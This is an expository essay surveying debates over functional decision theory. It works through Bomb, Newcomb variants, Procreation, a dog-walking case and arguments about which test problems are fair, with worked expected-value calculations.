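*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who debated Heighn as omnizoid, presents a case that doesn't require such extreme confidence. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates you to forecast whether, thirty years after being woken, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If he predicts that you would, he wakes you; otherwise, he leaves you asleep. Being awake is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years and must decide whether to cut off your leg.

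Suppose a waking life is worth $1,000,000 to you and losing the leg would reduce this by $300,000. If your procedure outputs "cut", you wake with probability 0.999, and the expected value is 0.999 × $700,000 = $699,300. If it outputs "keep", you wake with probability 0.001, and the expected value is $1,000. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, and would do so unless losing it removed nearly all the value of waking. CDT, EDT and Guaranteed Payoffs all recommend keeping it, since you are certainly awake.

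This resembles omnizoid's earlier example of a creator who makes only people who will cut off their legs. But the sleeper exists whether or not anyone wakes her, so nobody has to compare a life with never having existed. Unlike the hitchhiker, she also owes the predictor nothing.

A common reply to Bomb also fails in this case. Heighn stresses that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, so FDT's bad advice almost never does any harm. But here the harm is normal for FDT agents, since of every 1,000 who fall asleep, about 999 will wake and cut off a leg thirty years later.

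However, these agents have gained a great deal from the disposition that makes them lose a leg. With the same figures, the lives of 1,000 FDT agents are worth about $699 million in total, while those of 1,000 CDT agents are worth about $1 million, because only one of them wakes. The FDT agent who burns in Bomb has received nothing in return. People who think the hitchhiker should pay even if she feels no gratitude may therefore find the advice about the leg easier to accept than the advice about the bomb.

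## Judging a choice before or after the evidence is in

Anyone who defends the agent in Bomb has to explain why her choice was reasonable even though she burned to death. Demski tried to do this in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He judges a choice by the policy it belongs to, and judges the policy by its expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. By this standard, taking Left even if it holds a bomb is a better policy than paying the $100, and the agent who burns followed a good policy and was very unlucky.

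### A bet at good odds

Demski compares the critics of FDT to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the same institute, similarly argues that people who board a plane that later crashes were not foolish to board it, because they had to decide before they knew it would crash.

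Unlike the gambler and the passengers, who have no choice left to make by the time the bad news arrives, the agent in Bomb sees the bomb before she chooses. She is more like a passenger who sees from the gate that an engine is on fire and boards anyway because flying is very safe on average. Nobody would defend that passenger by citing the average, because she could have followed the better policy of boarding unless an engine is on fire. If Demski's defence works for Bomb, it must be because the predictor makes the corresponding policy ("take Left unless it holds a bomb") expensive.

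Vaniver's other example does include a predictor, who offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes him $1 if she doesn't, but nobody can force either of them to pay. He will pay her winnings only if he predicted that she would have paid after losing. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails. By Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar, since paying gains her nothing now. But if the predictor is always right, an agent who would keep the dollar never collects when she wins, so she makes nothing. An agent who would pay makes an average of 50 cents per bet.

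The prior has some appeal here because the coin could have landed heads. It is harder to say who benefits in Bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), the essay that restated the case as Bomb*, says proponents sometimes have the agent assume that she is in the one reality where the predictor erred, and that taking Left spares 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 other versions of herself the cost of Right. The essay adds that she has no reason to think these other versions exist.

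Demski argues that an agent can reach FDT's recommendation without supposing anything impossible. In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, an agent lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and compares what her acts would yield in each state. If the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", Left costs nothing in the first and kills her in the second, which has a probability of one in a trillion trillion. Right costs her $100 in the first state, so Left has the higher expected utility.

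However, this works only before she looks. Once she sees the bomb, she knows that the predictor expected her to take Right, so he is right if she takes Right and wrong if she takes Left. The states now depend on her choice, which Savage's method does not allow. If she instead uses "there is a bomb in Left" as the state, she is certain of it, and Right is better. Demski recognises that the problem can be set up this way, but thinks this leaves out the predictor, which is the interesting part.

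MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention expected utility under the prior as their standard of success. Demski explains that they concentrated on harder cases, in which an agent is uncertain about logic or mathematics and it is unclear what the prior should be. He agrees that they could have described a simple setting in which the claim that FDT does best is exactly true. He points to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory as a clearer example of the standard, since it ranks policies by their expected utility under the prior.

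### Where the prior comes from

Someone who judges a choice by the prior has to decide which prior to use, since a person's probabilities change over time. MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who has already seen the boxes. Demski admits that an updateless theory "changes the problem" by going back to an earlier point. He thinks this is legitimate because, in his view, anyone who states any decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure that would predictably put agents into it. He calls this procedure the "construction" and evaluates agents by how well they do when someone runs it.

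To construct Bomb, we have the predictor forecast an agent's choice, fill the boxes accordingly, and let her choose. If we repeat this with an FDT agent, she will almost always take an empty box and keep her $100. For other problems, the construction fails for some agents. For example, if the predictor is perfect, we cannot put someone who would take Left in front of a bomb. Demski counts this in favour of the agent's decision theory, since she has made a bad situation impossible.

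His rule is useful because the same scene can arise in more than one way. Suppose that in Vaniver's bet the coin lands tails, and the agent then notices that it has tails on both sides. If the organiser draws a coin for each bet from a bag containing equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, a policy of paying still earns 50 cents per bet on average. If he brings the same two-tailed coin every time, she never wins, and the policy loses $1 per bet. Under CDT and EDT, she should keep her dollar in both cases, because she can see that the coin is two-tailed. Under an updateless theory, she should pay in the first case and keep her dollar in the second.

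Readers of a thought experiment can be told the construction, but a person in the situation may not know it and would then need a probability for each possible construction. If *q* is the probability she gave to the bag before she saw the coin, a policy of paying has an expected value of *q* × $0.50 − (1 − *q*) × $1, which is positive only if *q* is more than two-thirds. She must keep using this *q* even though the coin landing tails is evidence against the bag. Demski's standard is therefore precise once the construction is given, but someone who applies it without knowing the construction has to rely on probabilities she assigned before she knew much about her situation.

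### The sandwich objection

MacAskill has a simpler objection to judging by the prior. Someone is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Her prior was that she prefers avocado, but she has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. She should obviously choose the hummus. MacAskill argues that FDT, as he understands it, would recommend the avocado because it has the higher expected utility under her prior.

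Demski replies that a policy may depend on what one learns. Suppose the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 6, and that before tasting them she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado. Under the prior, the policies have these expected values:

Always avocado: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Always hummus: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2

Whichever she turns out to prefer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

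The third policy is best, and under it she chooses hummus if she prefers hummus. If she finds that she prefers hummus, choosing avocado adds 0.3 × 6 to the total and choosing hummus adds 0.3 × 10. The prior of 0.3 weights both options equally, so it cannot change which is better. FDT's formula already works this way, since it treats the observation as an input to the decision procedure. MacAskill's example is therefore not a counterexample to FDT or to Demski's standard.

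In Bomb, the weights depend on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If she would take Left, the probability that she sees one is one in a trillion trillion, and if she would take Right, it is almost 1. Another commenter explains the difference in causal terms by imagining someone who builds an agent for a known problem. Her decision about how to build it causes both its later behaviour and any predictions that someone makes by examining it. In the sandwich case, nobody predicts the agent's choice, so the builder wants it to follow its tastes. On this account, FDT recommends whatever a CDT agent would build an agent to do.

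An updateless agent judges choices by her prior, but she still responds to evidence as everyone else does unless something outside her present situation depends on what she would do in it. In that case, she may choose the option that is worst for her in her present situation.

### A small game tree

The best overall plan can include moves that are not the best at the point where they are made. This can seem contradictory, but a game tree shows how it happens. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, the software engineer cousin_it (2014) represents such problems as games with one player. The tree branches at each choice and each chance event, and each path ends in a number for how good that outcome is. Points that the player cannot tell apart form an "information set", and she must follow the same strategy at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected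 utility.

The tree below shows the milder version of Bomb, in which a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb and the predictor errs 1% of the time. Right still costs $100. The predictor shows a simulated agent a fine in Left and records what she does. If Left is empty, the real agent takes it.

```
A: simulated agent sees a fine in Left
|
+-- takes Left
|     +-- 0.99: Left is empty, real agent loses $0
|     +-- 0.01: B: real agent sees a fine in Left
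|                 +-- takes Left:  loses $1,000
|                 +-- takes Right: loses $100
|
+-- takes Right
      +-- 0.01: Left is empty, real agent loses $0
      +-- 0.99: B: real agent sees a fine in Left
                  +-- takes Left:  loses $1,000
                  +-- takes Right: loses $100
```

There are four plans for what to do at A and at B:

| At A | At B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
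| Left | Left | $10 |
| Right | Right | $99 |
| Left | Right | $1 |
| Right | Left | $990 |

If the agent cannot tell A from B, she can follow only the first two plans. The first is far better, although it requires her to take Left at B, where Left is $900 worse than Right. Randomising doesn't help. If she tosses a coin separately at each point, her expected loss is $275.

If she can tell A from B, the third plan is the best, and it avoids the bad move. More generally, when a player always knows where she is in the tree and remembers how she got there, the best plan never includes a move that is worse than another at a point she might reach, because replacing that move would improve the whole plan. The conflict in Bomb therefore arises only because the simulated agent's choice and the real agent's choice count as a single choice.

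Demski describes FDT's advice as the best strategy in such a game, and CDT's advice as what follows from also requiring "subgame-optimality", which means that the strategy should be best in each later part of the game taken separately. In ordinary game theory, a part of the game tree counts as a subgame only if the player can distinguish every point in it from every point outside it. The part that begins at B is therefore not a subgame if the agent cannot tell B from A. To apply the requirement there, a defender of CDT also has to hold that the agent knows she is at B.

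The model's supporters acknowledge that it has limits. The probabilities at the chance points cannot depend directly on the player's strategy, so a prediction has to be modeled as an additional choice she makes. cousin_it notes that some people accept this, while others think it raises confusing questions about what it means to observe something. The model also cannot represent problems that depend on uncertainty about logic. Demski also says it does not cover games with several players. His standard is exact for problems like Bomb, but Yudkowsky and Soares make broader claims for FDT.

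### Perhaps you are the simulation

One defender of functional decision theory, commenting on MacAskill's post, argued that if the predictor simulates what you would do after reading that there is a bomb in Left, you should take Left because you are almost certainly the simulation. That probability is right for someone who would take Left, since the simulated agent always sees a bomb and the real agent sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. Someone who would take Right has only about a half chance of being the simulation.

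A commenter called dxu made a more ambitious version of the argument in January 2019, in the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Dxu was replying to Schwarz's complaint that it is too late to avoid blackmail once the threat has arrived. Dxu thinks this intuition is powerful but mistaken, because an outcome can depend on something that never happens. In dxu's example, a superintelligence called Omega predicts the result of a chess game between you and Garry Kasparov, and gives you $500 if you would win. The game never takes place, but whether you get the money depends on how you would have played.

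Dxu then describes the same case from the point of view of your hypothetical self. You are suddenly in a white void, facing Kasparov across a chessboard, with no idea that you are hypothetical or that a real you has $500 at stake. He argues that every thought experiment about FDT could have been written from this point of view, including the blackmail case. There, if you pay, you are almost certainly the real victim, but if you refuse, you are probably hypothetical and your refusal has kept the real you from being threatened, so you should refuse. The argument does not require anyone to run a simulation, since people can write from the perspective of someone who does not exist, as novelists do.

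Schwarz insisted that he is the real one. He also answered that he could see what dxu probably meant, but that the comment contained no argument that this was relevant to rational choice.

This seems right about the stronger version. The chess example shows that a person's hypothetical behaviour can affect what she gets, which no one disputes, but it doesn't show that she should be unsure whether she is real. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a blackmailer might predict a victim's reaction from his nervous body language, without creating a second mind that the victim could turn out to be. A person can be unsure whether she is made of flesh or running on a computer, but it doesn't seem that she could reasonably doubt that she exists.

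The version that relies on a real simulation is more plausible, but the same critic noticed that it also gives CDT agents a reason to refuse. If the victim might be a simulation in the blackmailer's head, and she cares about the real person, refusing may cause the blackmailer to leave that person alone. Whether CDT recommends refusing depends on the probabilities and payoffs.

In the case of the $1,000 fine, suppose the agent follows CDT, does not know whether she is at A or B, and cares only about the real agent's money. If she expects to take Left at both points, then in 100 runs she will see a fine about 101 times, 100 of them as the simulation, so she is 99% confident that she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left instead of Right reduces the real agent's chance of finding a fine from 99% to 1%. Since the real agent would lose $1,000 if she found one, this saves $980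 on average. If she is real, taking Left costs her an extra $900. At these odds, she should take Left. But if she expects to take Right at both points, she is only about 50% confident that she is the simulation, and taking Left as the simulation would save the real agent only $98. She should then take Right. CDT therefore supports whichever choice she expects to make. If the simulation defence succeeds, it shows that CDT sometimes permits taking Left, which is a weak reason to replace CDT with FDT.

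Bentham's Bulldog has heard the simulation defence from many supporters of FDT and finds it bizarre. He says he knows he is not the simulation because he is conscious, and a critic can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious. Some readers replied that if the agent could tell by introspection that she was not the simulation, this difference between them might affect their choices, and the simulation would predict her badly. A commenter on MacAskill's post had mentioned another possible reply, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must be conscious.

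The first reply assumes that being conscious would change what the agent does, but it might not. An unconscious simulation could go through the same steps, produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation", and take Right for that reason. That sentence would be false, but the simulation would still predict the real agent's choice perfectly. She could therefore be certain that she is real and still choose as the simulation did.

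This removes the doubt about who she is, but it leaves FDT's recommendation unchanged. The agent can compare the possible outputs of her procedure while knowing that she is the one in front of the bomb. The simulation defence is meant to make the recommendation easier to accept, and a supporter of FDT does not need it.

### Caring only about oneself

Bentham's Bulldog's other objection relies on decision theorists' usual assumption that the agent in these examples is self-interested. A self-interested simulation, he says, would care about itself and not about the man it was modelled on, so it would have no reason to save that man $100.

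Wei Dai had raised the same point in 2019, and he considered it the only version of the Bomb argument that works, at least against applying an updateless theory to humans. Suppose the simulated agent also sees a bomb. A selfish person could reason that if she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right. Wei Dai regards this as the intuitively correct answer, and an updateless theory cannot give it.

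This is because such a theory limits what an agent can value. It assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, which describe everything that happens but don't indicate which person is the agent. In the game tree, for example, each path ends in a single number, which can't record that the outcome is bad for the person at B but doesn't matter to the person at A. An agent whose values fit this format has to care about her copies as much as herself. Wei Dai presumes that the same restriction applies to FDT, so Heighn's reply that FDT works with any utility function needs a qualification. FDT can accommodate an agent who cares only about one woman and her exact copies, but not one who cares only about whichever of them she happens to be.

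People plausibly do have values of this second kind. One defender of FDT gives the example of someone who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two for the other copy. Beforehand, the person wants the chooser to give the other copy two scoops, since he might be either of them. Once he knows that he is the chooser, he would rather have his own scoop. The defender accepts that FDT deals badly with such selfishness but doesn't consider this a fault, because other theories also have trouble with it and he doesn't think such selfishness is rational.

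In the discussion of Wei Dai's comment, another reader objected that before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left. Wei Dai agreed, but answered that if she has not done so, she can say that Right is now the rational choice given her values. He did not know how to reply to her unless someone could show that those values are mistaken. The reader then suggested that after seeing the bomb, she could adopt an updateless theory with a utility function that counts only the copies who have seen it and had not bound themselves, and that this theory would recommend Right. Wei Dai accepted the calculation but thought she would no longer be selfish in the original sense, because she would have exchanged her values for different and perhaps alien ones. He thought she might reasonably want to consider that for a long time first.

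Wei Dai considers this a problem for people more than for AI systems. People already have selfish values, and a decision theory for them should perhaps be able to handle those values. The builder of an AI system can choose its values, and Dai sees no sense in choosing selfish ones. He thinks an updateless theory is fine for building AI systems, at least as far as this issue goes.

His explanation does not account for every case in which people reject FDT's advice. It assumes that the agent might be a simulation, but Bomb* works equally well if the predictor studied her brain and simulated nobody. In that version, there is no copy whose interests could conflict with hers, and most people would still take Right. Selfishness can explain this only if it extends to merely possible selves, so that she does not care how she would have fared if the predictor had been right about her.

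### Bomb as a ransomware attack

In July 2026, a defender of FDT who describes himself as only just a published academic decision theorist offered a different way to make the advice seem normal. The note in MacAskill's example requires a predictor who forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The defender argues that such a predictor is in effect another player, so the problem belongs to game theory.

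The defender compares Bomb to ransomware. Encrypting a company's data corresponds to placing the bomb. Paying $100 to recover the data corresponds to taking Right, and refusing to pay, which causes the company a large loss, corresponds to taking Left. The criminal also loses if the company refuses, because he has wasted his effort and attracted the police. He therefore predicts the company's response first, and attacks only if he expects it to pay. The defender says he has added only the criminal's loss to Bomb, to give the predictor a reason to act as he does.

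The criminal attacks a company that would pay, and it loses $100. He doesn't attack a company that would refuse unless he misjudges it, which happens once in a trillion trillion times, and then the company loses its data. The defender accepts this loss because the same policy protects the company in every other case, and he points out that good strategies in games often do badly in some branches to do better in the rest.

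The comparison makes the policy easier to understand, because many people think companies should refuse to pay ransoms. But, as with blackmail, they usually think so because paying encourages further attacks, and the choice in Bomb has no such consequences. If we assume no criminal will ever learn how the company responded, the ransomware case becomes Schwarz's blackmail case, and people who thought his victim should pay will say the same about the company.

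Moving the problem into game theory does not favour FDT either. When a criminal has already encrypted a company's data, game theorists usually ask whether refusing to pay would still be in the company's interest. If it would not, they call the company's threat to refuse "not credible", and a rational criminal who knows this will attack. FDT's advice is reasonable only if the company can be relied on to refuse anyway. The defender acknowledges the dispute over whether to honour a commitment after it has stopped being worthwhile, which he regards as one of the oldest in game theory. He says that critics judge the choice in the situation that has actually arisen, while defenders judge the policy, and he does not think the word "rational" settles which of them is correct.

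## Which test cases are fair

Supporters of FDT can also reply that a counterexample is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it does worse. If they are right, any case in which followers of FDT do worse than their rivals is unfair.

They informally define a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They think Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor responds only to whether she will take one box, not to how she decides. If he instead left the box empty because a brain scan showed that she followed CDT, they would agree that he was treating her unfairly.

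### Demons who punish a theory

Critics and defenders of FDT agree that one can't refute a theory by imagining someone who punishes its followers. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid describes a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and says the demon is irrelevant to whether FDT is correct. One can invent a similar demon for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else.

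In a comment on Schwarz's post, Artifax explained the reason for ignoring cases in which a demon pays agents according to the decision theory they already follow. An agent's choices can't change which theory she was following when the demon looked. No advice would help her, so the demon's payments are not evidence about which advice is good.

Omnizoid concludes from this that being rational sometimes makes people poorer, so the wealth of one-boxers doesn't show that taking one box is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent does, which she controls even if she has no say in which decision procedure she has.

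Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot make the distinction between fair and unfair problems precise. In their example, someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Each player presses a red or a green button, and the copy presses red. Carl, who follows CDT, can press green and avoid the punishment. Fiona presses whatever her copy presses, so she always loses. The punishment depends only on what the players do, yet the game is plainly rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with Carl's in a game where players are punished for acting as a copy of Carl does. But they know of no principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, and they are not sure that a match always exists.

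### Whether Procreation is one problem or two

In Procreation, the son believes that his father followed FDT, so the father plays much the same role as Fiona's copy. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn objects that the case therefore gives FDT and CDT followers different problems. By his figures, a son who follows FDT chooses between $99,000 for having a child and $10,000 for staying childless. A son who follows CDT assumes that his father had a child, so he chooses between $100,000 and $1,000,000. Heighn thinks comparing the two sons is like criticising CDT because EDT earns more in Newcomb's problem than CDT earns in Parfit's hitchhiker.

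Part of this difference arises because Heighn adjusts the FDT son's figures for the chance that the son never exists, but doesn't adjust the CDT son's. If the father followed FDT, and FDT recommends having a child, both sons have the same 99% chance of existing. The CDT son's prospects are then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the FDT son's are worth $99,000.

The rest of the difference is what would have happened if each son's procedure had output "do not". The FDT son's father would probably have stayed childless too, while the CDT son's father would still have had a child. Heighn treats this as part of the problem each son faces, but a supporter of CDT does not, because neither son can affect what his father did.

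Heighn holds that a problem used to compare theories should give each theory the same payoffs and probabilities. He tries to do this with Procreation*, where father and son always use the same procedure. The table gives each son's prospects before anyone knows whether he will exist. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier count of families.

| Version | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
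| Procreation (father followed FDT) | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| Father followed CDT | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Procreation* (father followed the son's procedure) | $99,000 | $10,000 |

CDT does better in the original case, FDT does better in Heighn's version, and they tie when the father follows CDT. The sons' results therefore depend heavily on the assumptions about their fathers.

When Heighn complained that FDT agents in Procreation cannot do better than have the child, omnizoid answered that they could follow CDT. Heighn replied that this wasn't an option, since the question was only whether to have a child. Heighn is right that the agent isn't choosing a theory. But the agent can choose to stay childless, even after a lifetime of following FDT.

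A better answer is that the objection does not depend on comparing FDT agents with CDT agents. The objection is that FDT recommends having the child and that having the child is irrational. Schwarz prompted Heighn's reply by remarking that FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents, but he could withdraw that remark and keep the objection. He could even make it using Procreation*, where FDT still recommends that the man have the child, even though he knows that he exists and that he would be happier without one.

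Fairness matters more to the defenders of FDT, because their main argument for the theory is that its followers do better.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz attacks that argument with a 2022 case called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent faces the usual two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in Newcomb's original problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concluded that she would take two boxes there, and left it empty if it concluded that she would take one.

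Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, since the demon did not try to predict that choice. If the demon is always right, people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and people who would take two get $1,001,000. One reader suggested that an FDT agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and two in the Revenge. Schwarz agreed, and pointed out that this is why the agent gets only $1,000.

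Newcomb's Revenge challenges only the claim that FDT agents generally do better. It isn't an objection to what FDT recommends there, because CDT and EDT recommend the same thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered almost the same case. In one of their examples of an unfair problem, a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to people she expects would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They set it aside because it punishes an agent in one problem for what the agent would do in another. Schwarz does not see why this makes his case less fair than Newcomb's problem, where the demon in effect gives a million dollars to anyone it believes is disposed to take one box. Bentham's Bulldog gives a simpler version with a single box and agrees that Newcomb's problem is unfair "in precisely this way".

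In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor forecasts the choice the agent is now making, whereas the demon in the Revenge forecasts a choice she may never have to make. This difference matters to supporters of FDT, who think that what the agent decides now settles the forecast. Supporters of CDT think that the agent cannot affect the contents of the opaque box in either case, so they have no reason to care which choice the demon was forecasting.

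Schwarz considers the two cases equally far-fetched, and says that without more information about the world, nobody can tell which disposition pays better. With perfect predictors, one can work out the break-even point. Let *w* be the share of Newcomb's problems among all the agent's encounters of these two kinds. Her average winnings are then:

Disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem: *w* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *w*) × $1,000

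Disposed to take two: *w* × $1,000 + (1 − *w*) × $1,001,000

Being disposed to take one box pays better if *w* is more than about 0.5003, so she only needs to meet Newcomb's predictor slightly more often than the vengeful demon.

### Whether the demon deceives anyone

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog on LessWrong, gives a different reason for excluding the Revenge. The essay allows a predictor to simulate the agent perfectly, provided that the agent knows everything about the situation in advance, including what kinds of simulation she might be in, and that the predictor observes only what she does, not which theory she follows.

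Suppose the demon in Newcomb's Revenge runs a simulation of the agent and tells it that it is facing Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent and the real one receive different inputs, so an FDT agent who knows about the arrangement can choose an output for each:

| Simulated agent, told it faces Newcomb's problem | Real agent, in the Revenge | Real agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $0 |
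| One box | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,001,000 |

An FDT agent's best plan is to take two boxes in both places, which earns her as much as a CDT agent. She does worse only if the simulated agent wrongly believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. The essay excludes the case because of this deception.

The essay defends the ban on deception by arguing that any theory can win if deception is allowed. In a simpler case, an agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but the truth is the reverse. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend A, so their followers get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which always recommends the opposite of CDT, earns its followers $10.

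A reader objected that the ban defeats the demon's purpose. If the simulated agent knows that the real one faces the Revenge, it can work out that it is a simulation, and its behaviour no longer shows what the real agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The author replied that neither agent needs to know which one it is, as long as both have accurate probabilities for the problems and simulations they might be in.

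He illustrated this with two games. Mini Newcomb has stakes of $1 and $1,000, and Bloody Revenge has stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. The payoff in Bloody Revenge depends on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb. If an FDT agent seems to be in Mini Newcomb but thinks either game might be under way, she should take two boxes, because she risks losing about $1,000 for a chance to gain $1 billion. FDT therefore has no settled answer to Mini Newcomb until someone specifies which other problems are possible and how likely they are.

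This partly answers Schwarz. An FDT agent who knows the value of *w* can do the break-even calculation herself and adopt whichever disposition earns more, so on average she does at least as well as a CDT agent. The Revenge hurts her only when it is more common than she expected. The drawback is that whether she should take one box from Newcomb's predictor depends on how many vengeful demons there are, even if she will never meet one.

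The charge of deception also assumes that the demon runs a simulation. Schwarz says only that the demon tried to detect what the agent would do. If it worked this out from a brain scan, there may have been nobody with a false belief. Defenders would then have to rely on the objection that the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem.

### Whether the cases cancel out

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also argues that the Revenge would not matter even if it counted, because a mirror-image case favors FDT. In "Newcomb's Apology", a predictor simulates the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box if and only if she would take one box there. As in the Revenge, everyone takes both boxes, but here FDT agents leave with $1,001,000 and CDT agents with $1,000.

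The essay proposes giving each problem a weight and adding up the weighted scores:

| Problem | FDT agent receives | CDT agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Someone pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Someone pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weight, they cancel out, and so do the last two problems. Only Newcomb's problem is left, and FDT wins it by $999,000.

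A mirror image of Newcomb's problem does not cancel FDT's lead over CDT in the original. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if he expects the agent to take both boxes in this very problem. FDT and CDT then both recommend taking both boxes, and the agents tie at $1,001,000. FDT's recommendation changes with the predictor's rule, whereas CDT recommends two boxes under either rule, and this counts in FDT's favour. In the Revenge, by contrast, reversing the demon's rule does reverse which agent gets rich.

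But the argument from symmetry also needs the Revenge and the Apology to have equal weight, and the only reason the essay gives is that they are "in some sense symmetrical". Schwarz thinks that the Revenge is completely analogous to Newcomb's problem itself. If those two have equal weight and the Apology has none, CDT comes out slightly ahead. Let *n*, *r* and *a* be the weights of Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology. FDT's overall lead is then

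*n* × $999,000 + (*a* − *r*) × $1,000,000,

which is positive roughly when *n* + *a* is greater than *r*. Whether it is depends on how often people meet each kind of predictor, and symmetry cannot tell us that.

### Walking Alice's dog

In May 2020 a commenter on Schwarz's post, signing as D, described a case with no demon and very little money. Schwarz tidied up the case and later added a pointer to it in the post, as another example of CDT agents doing better than FDT agents.

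On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She can't force him to pay, but she convinces him of the following story. Before paying him, she had read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and concluded that if she gave him $20 and later asked for $9 back, FDT would recommend returning it. This amused her so much that she gave him the $20. Otherwise she would have given him only $10.

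If FDT's output is "return it", Alice pays $20, Fred gives back $9, and he ends up with $11. If the output is "keep it", she pays only $10. So FDT recommends returning the money, as Alice predicted. A CDT or EDT agent who has received $20 keeps all of it.

Alice's reasoning doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she works out FDT's recommendation correctly with probability *c*, and asks for money back only if she paid $20. Then:

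Return it: *c* × $11 + (1 − *c*) × $10

Keep it: *c* × $10 + (1 − *c*) × $20

Returning the $9 is better if *c* is more than 10/11, or about 91%.

D meant this as a version of the transparent Newcomb's problem without the distracting details. In the original, the gift is enormous and the agent loses it if she is too greedy. D suspected that these details make taking one box sound right. Here Fred has earned the money and already has it in his wallet.

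Alice never examined Fred and doesn't need to know what theory he follows. She would have paid any other dog-walker $20 too. D acknowledged that someone might call her unfair, but thought the case is fair by any normal definition, because Fred's theory doesn't affect what she does.

A defender of FDT can make the same complaint here that Heighn made about Procreation. Alice's payment depends on what FDT recommends, so it depends on Fred's own decision procedure if he follows FDT but not if he follows CDT. The case can be amended in the same way, so that Alice bases each dog-walker's payment on what their own procedure would recommend. She then pays FDT agents $20 and CDT agents $10. FDT agents return $9, which leaves them with $11, a dollar more than CDT agents.

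In D's version, the CDT agents get half their pay because of what FDT recommends. If FDT had recommended keeping the money, Alice would have paid everyone $10. Fred's $9 is part of the cost of an arrangement that benefits every dog-walker, but the others pay nothing for it. If Fred cares only about his own money, it is hard to see why he should be the one to pay.

### Whose definition of fairness

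Part of fairness can be stated without favouring any decision theory. A problem rewards choices and not theories if any two agents who make the same choice in it would get the same payoff, even if they use different decision procedures.

Newcomb's problem passes this test, at least if the predictor is equally good at predicting everyone. A case in which a demon pays followers of CDT fails it. So do the Revenge and the Apology, because two people who both take two boxes can leave with very different sums. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares against Schwarz, who claims that the Revenge is as fair as Newcomb's problem.

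However, Procreation and the dog-walking case also pass this test. If the father followed FDT, a son is miserable if he has a child and happy if he doesn't, whatever his reasons. Any dog-walker ends up with $11 if he returns the $9 and $20 if he keeps it. CDT agents do better than FDT agents in both cases, so by this test FDT does lose in some fair problems.

To exclude these cases, a defender has to add that the father's choice and Alice's payment both depend on the output of FDT, which an FDT agent determines and a CDT agent does not. This condition relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation FDT tells agents to consider when they choose. Schwarz made this criticism in his referee report, asking what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A supporter of CDT will say even Newcomb's problem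 is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz could dimly see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he considered it "tailored to FDT".

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill similarly calls it a weak argument to say that FDT does best in fair problems without defining them or explaining why they are of special interest. He adds that a definition would not be enough. Supporters of CDT believe that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so citing that problem as a success for FDT assumes what is in dispute.

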